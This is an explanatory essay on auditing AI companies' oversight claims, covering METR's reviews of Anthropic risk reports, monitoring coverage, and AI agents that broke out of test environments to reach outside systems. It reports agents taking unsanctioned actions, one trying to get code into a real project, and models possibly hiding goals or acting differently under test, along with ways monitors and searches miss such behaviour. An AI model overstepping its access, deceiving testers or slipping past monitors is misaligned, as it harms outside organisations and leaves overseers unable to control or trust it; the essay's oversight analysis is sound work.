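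METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the process in more detail. Anthropic's report covered the chance that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small METR team drafts of the report and of its own internal review. The draft report included five passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. The team asked Anthropic's staff more than two dozen questions in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document, and sent its finished review to Anthropic for clearance on 4 March. METR mentions no formal interviews or site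 visits.

In response to the questions, Anthropic disclosed problems that its report did not mention. It told METR that an automated scan of its training environments had failed on 4% of them, although staff had done a basic check of those by hand. It also disclosed flaws in a set of experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was mildly reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

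METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR also drew some of its assurance from outside the company, saying it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

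METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearer 100%. If a monitor checks a random tenth of sessions and catches everything in them, a single bad action has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. A problem that occurs in 22 sessions has about a 90% chance of being detected (1 − 0.9²²). Checking a tenth of sessions can therefore reveal recurring problems, but it cannot support a claim about every action.

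METR also recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring and code reviews by trying to defeat them. METR had assessed and agreed with a written argument that relied partly on these safeguards. That agreement is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than seeing them catch a planted violation would be.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's second review of 2026 shows how access to unpublished evidence can expose an inaccurate statement. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

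Five of the 16 had initially given answers suggesting it might. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misread the question or become more pessimistic about the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question as intended. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

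The survey's wording, which Anthropic shared with METR, showed other weaknesses. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic also told employees on the form that it would use the survey to help rule out a higher risk level. METR found the evidence inadequate, but its own tests and months of public use led it to agree with Anthropic's conclusion.

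This was a survey about a model's abilities, but an auditor of human approvals would face similar problems. If a manager follows up only with reviewers who refuse, the log may include the final approval but not the conversation. Even METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up messages, though it had no reason to think that staff had come under strong pressure.

### Who controls the review?

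Anthropic could redact METR's March and spring reviews or veto their publication. In the March review, METR reworded one point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. The spring review had no redactions. METR did not state in either review who paid for it.

A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the company never edits a review, because readers may see only the favourable ones. METR had some protection against this because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers could have noticed that it was missing, although they would not have known what it contained.

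Access and terms varied later in the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company again had a veto. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's review of the text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later. For this review, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

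In this last review, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement is sharper than those in the spring, which might reflect better access or more capable models.

METR has also tested a company's oversight directly. In October 2026, it reported that a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring system had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). An exercise like this can show that a monitor misses something, which reading about the monitor could not. It tests software in the way a seeded test checks a reviewer.

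### Which assurance level could test an approval?

The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* come from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit, in January 2026 to promote independent audits. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level, AAL-1, as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal. Their proposed audits cover a company's internal use of its models as well as its products, so they would cover the agents that broke out of tests.

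METR's March review most resembles AAL-1. It took three weeks and relied largely on the company's documents and answers. An auditor working this way could notice that a company's claims contradict each other, or that the company has too few reviewers for the number of approvals it reports. Otherwise, the auditor would have to rely on the company's claim that the approvals took place.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could seriously test a claim such as "a person approves every critical action", because it includes log samples and staff interviews.

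| Part of the claim | What an AAL-2 auditor could do | What could still defeat the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare a sample of actions from network or server records with the approvals | A hidden route that appears in none of the records |
| Authorised approver | Match approvals with staff lists and keys | Someone else using the approver's key |
| Prior and specific approval | Compare times and the exact content approved | Records that the company falsified as it wrote them |
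| Ability to refuse | Interview approvers separately about workload and past refusals | Staff who fear for their jobs |
| Influence | Look for refusals that changed an outcome | Too few refusals to judge, unless the auditor also plants bad proposals |

The auditor should write the planted proposals into the contract. The table applies only if the company is careless at worst. If the company might stage approvals for the auditor, only the highest level, which The Decoder describes as "treaty-grade", is meant to be adequate, and that level is not yet feasible.

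Anthropic's claim about its test classifier would be a good first subject for an AAL-2 audit. An auditor could restate it as a claim that, in every test of an unreleased model during one month, the classifier stopped each escape attempt before it took effect and a named employee responded to the alert within, say, ten minutes. The classifier's log would show which attempts it flagged, and the alert system would show who responded and when. To find attempts the classifier missed, the auditor would need network records from outside the test environment.

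### How the escapes came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in the incidents, the earliest in April.

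The search had missed a fourth break-in. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts (the records of what the models did), and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that they included an incident from January with an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's involvement had exposed a gap in the search before its reviewers read any of the overlooked transcripts.

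Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have taken a person over 150,000 hours, or about 77 years of full-time work. Using an AI reviewer was reasonable, but one version of Claude may share another's blind spots. In March, METR had recommended that Anthropic use several different AI models for important reviews and have people check their accuracy. An outside auditor could do this for random samples of both the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and those the first scan discarded.

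The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected a similar problem much faster. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test. AISI (2026) says it contained the incident within about an hour. The agents had been active on the live internet since 25 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

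AISI ran its tests 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The rate was therefore about 21% for Mythos 5 and 1% for the other six models combined. These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and Mythos 5 was running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

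In the most serious case, an agent tried to get its code accepted into a real project. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The maintainer acted as a human in the loop, but neither AISI nor Anthropic had arranged this.

| Incident | What revealed it | Time from the event to publication |
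|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, late July | Unusual network traffic | About a week |
| First three Anthropic break-ins, from April | A search of old transcripts after OpenAI's announcement | Up to three months or so |
| Fourth Anthropic break-in, January | Gathering transcripts for METR | Over seven months |

AISI's security team was watching its network traffic, which provided an independent record. Anthropic's transcripts also recorded what had happened, but nobody had read them. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring largely did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

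In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) challenges Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if its models behaved badly, pointing out that the company had not noticed these intrusions until OpenAI's announcement prompted a review. The objection is strong, but thezvi overstates the scale by saying that Claude had unintended internet access in all 141,006 runs. Anthropic says it searched those runs because it believed Claude could have obtained access in them.

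Without these disclosures, the affected organisations might still have found traces of the break-ins in their own logs, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline of OpenAI's intrusion. But an organisation that finds an intruder usually cannot tell that it is an AI model in another company's test. The unwelcome code that the project maintainer saw did not show that the British government was running an experiment. Anthropic did not know about its own incidents for months, so during that time even honest answers would not have revealed them to an auditor.

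A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents to disclose than one that does not, so comparing companies by the number of incidents they report would reward those that search least. An auditor should also ask each company what share of its agents' work it has searched, and with what method.

Missing logs can make such a search impossible. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap during which neither the filters nor their logging worked for these chats. The chats were not agents' actions, but missing logs can obstruct an audit of agents in the same way. An auditor who sampled the filter's log would have found no violations because there were no entries. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own report.

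Some of the surviving records may also be false. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the Italian company noze, reports that METR found 7% of the transcripts it examined were "spoofed". If that is right, even investigators working inside OpenAI's offices would have needed a second record to check the transcripts against.

### The case for limited access

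Companies have a reasonable case for withholding some information. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it redacted text that could help people misuse AI, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of disclosure. An attacker, or a future model trained on the text, could also use a full description of a monitoring system to avoid detection.

METR's March review provides some independent support for this. The reviewers read all five withheld passages and concluded that publishing them would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. They thought the company could have released some information from one passage with little downside. They also corrected the company's stated reasons for withholding two passages. One was labelled as intellectual property but was only commercially sensitive, and the other involved operational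 security as well as public safety.

Critics can still object that the company chooses what the reviewer sees. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared privately, and no reviewer can judge an omission they don't know about. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details are legitimately confidential, but conclude that outsiders need deep and secure access to them, because publication alone cannot earn well-founded trust and third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish a log, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

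Critics also want someone other than the company's management to start the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, as thezvi notes. METR later reviewed parts of the report. A review by invitation may be thorough, but a company could stop inviting reviewers after a bad year.

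It is also hard for auditors to be independent of AI companies because so much of the relevant expertise and money is inside those companies. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, and a donation from an employee is different from a fee paid by the employer, but an auditor should still disclose both.

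### Auditors by New Year's Eve

In September 2026, six companies made a political commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls" by signing a White House accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. In October, the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

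On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and settle minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January.

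Awkwardly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they settle the standards that the auditors might check. If a standard requires only "appropriate human oversight", almost any arrangement will pass. The standards would be more useful if they listed the actions that need a person's approval, required a record outside the agent's control, and let the auditor plant bad proposals without warning.

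The companies will also choose the auditors. Listed companies choose their financial auditors too, but US law makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and a public board inspects the larger audit firms. An AI company breaks no law by missing a deadline in a nonbinding accord. Customers should therefore look for the terms of each appointment, including who can dismiss the auditor and whether the auditor can publish without permission.

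### Powers that do not need an invitation

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, request access to source code, and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice also says that companies whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026).

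These powers are better suited to checking some claims about oversight than others. Free access to a model lets evaluators test how it behaves, but approval records are kept elsewhere, so the Commission would have to ask for them separately. The EU's AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that the exemption covers internal tests of unreleased models, even though several of the break-ins happened during tests.

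In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony from a company that it suspects of deceiving consumers. If a company falsely told customers that a person approved every critical action, the FTC could treat the statement as a deceptive practice. It could obtain staff schedules, internal messages and approval logs that the company would probably not show in a voluntary review. But the agency generally keeps such material confidential while it investigates, so customers and researchers might see only the final complaint or settlement.

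California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to companies' claims about oversight. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to word their claims about oversight carefully, and possibly to make fewer of them.

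Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers catastrophic harm and incidents that injure or kill someone. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody could easily fall outside the definition, so the law might not have forced the July disclosures. The deadline also starts only at discovery, so it doesn't help when the company has not searched its logs.

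Employees may know about a problem before anyone looks for it. The Californian law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee in that role could report that the people who receive a classifier's alerts routinely ignore them. The law does not protect contractors, such as one who approves agents' actions all day without time to read them. It also mainly covers catastrophic danger, which rushed approvals may not obviously pose.
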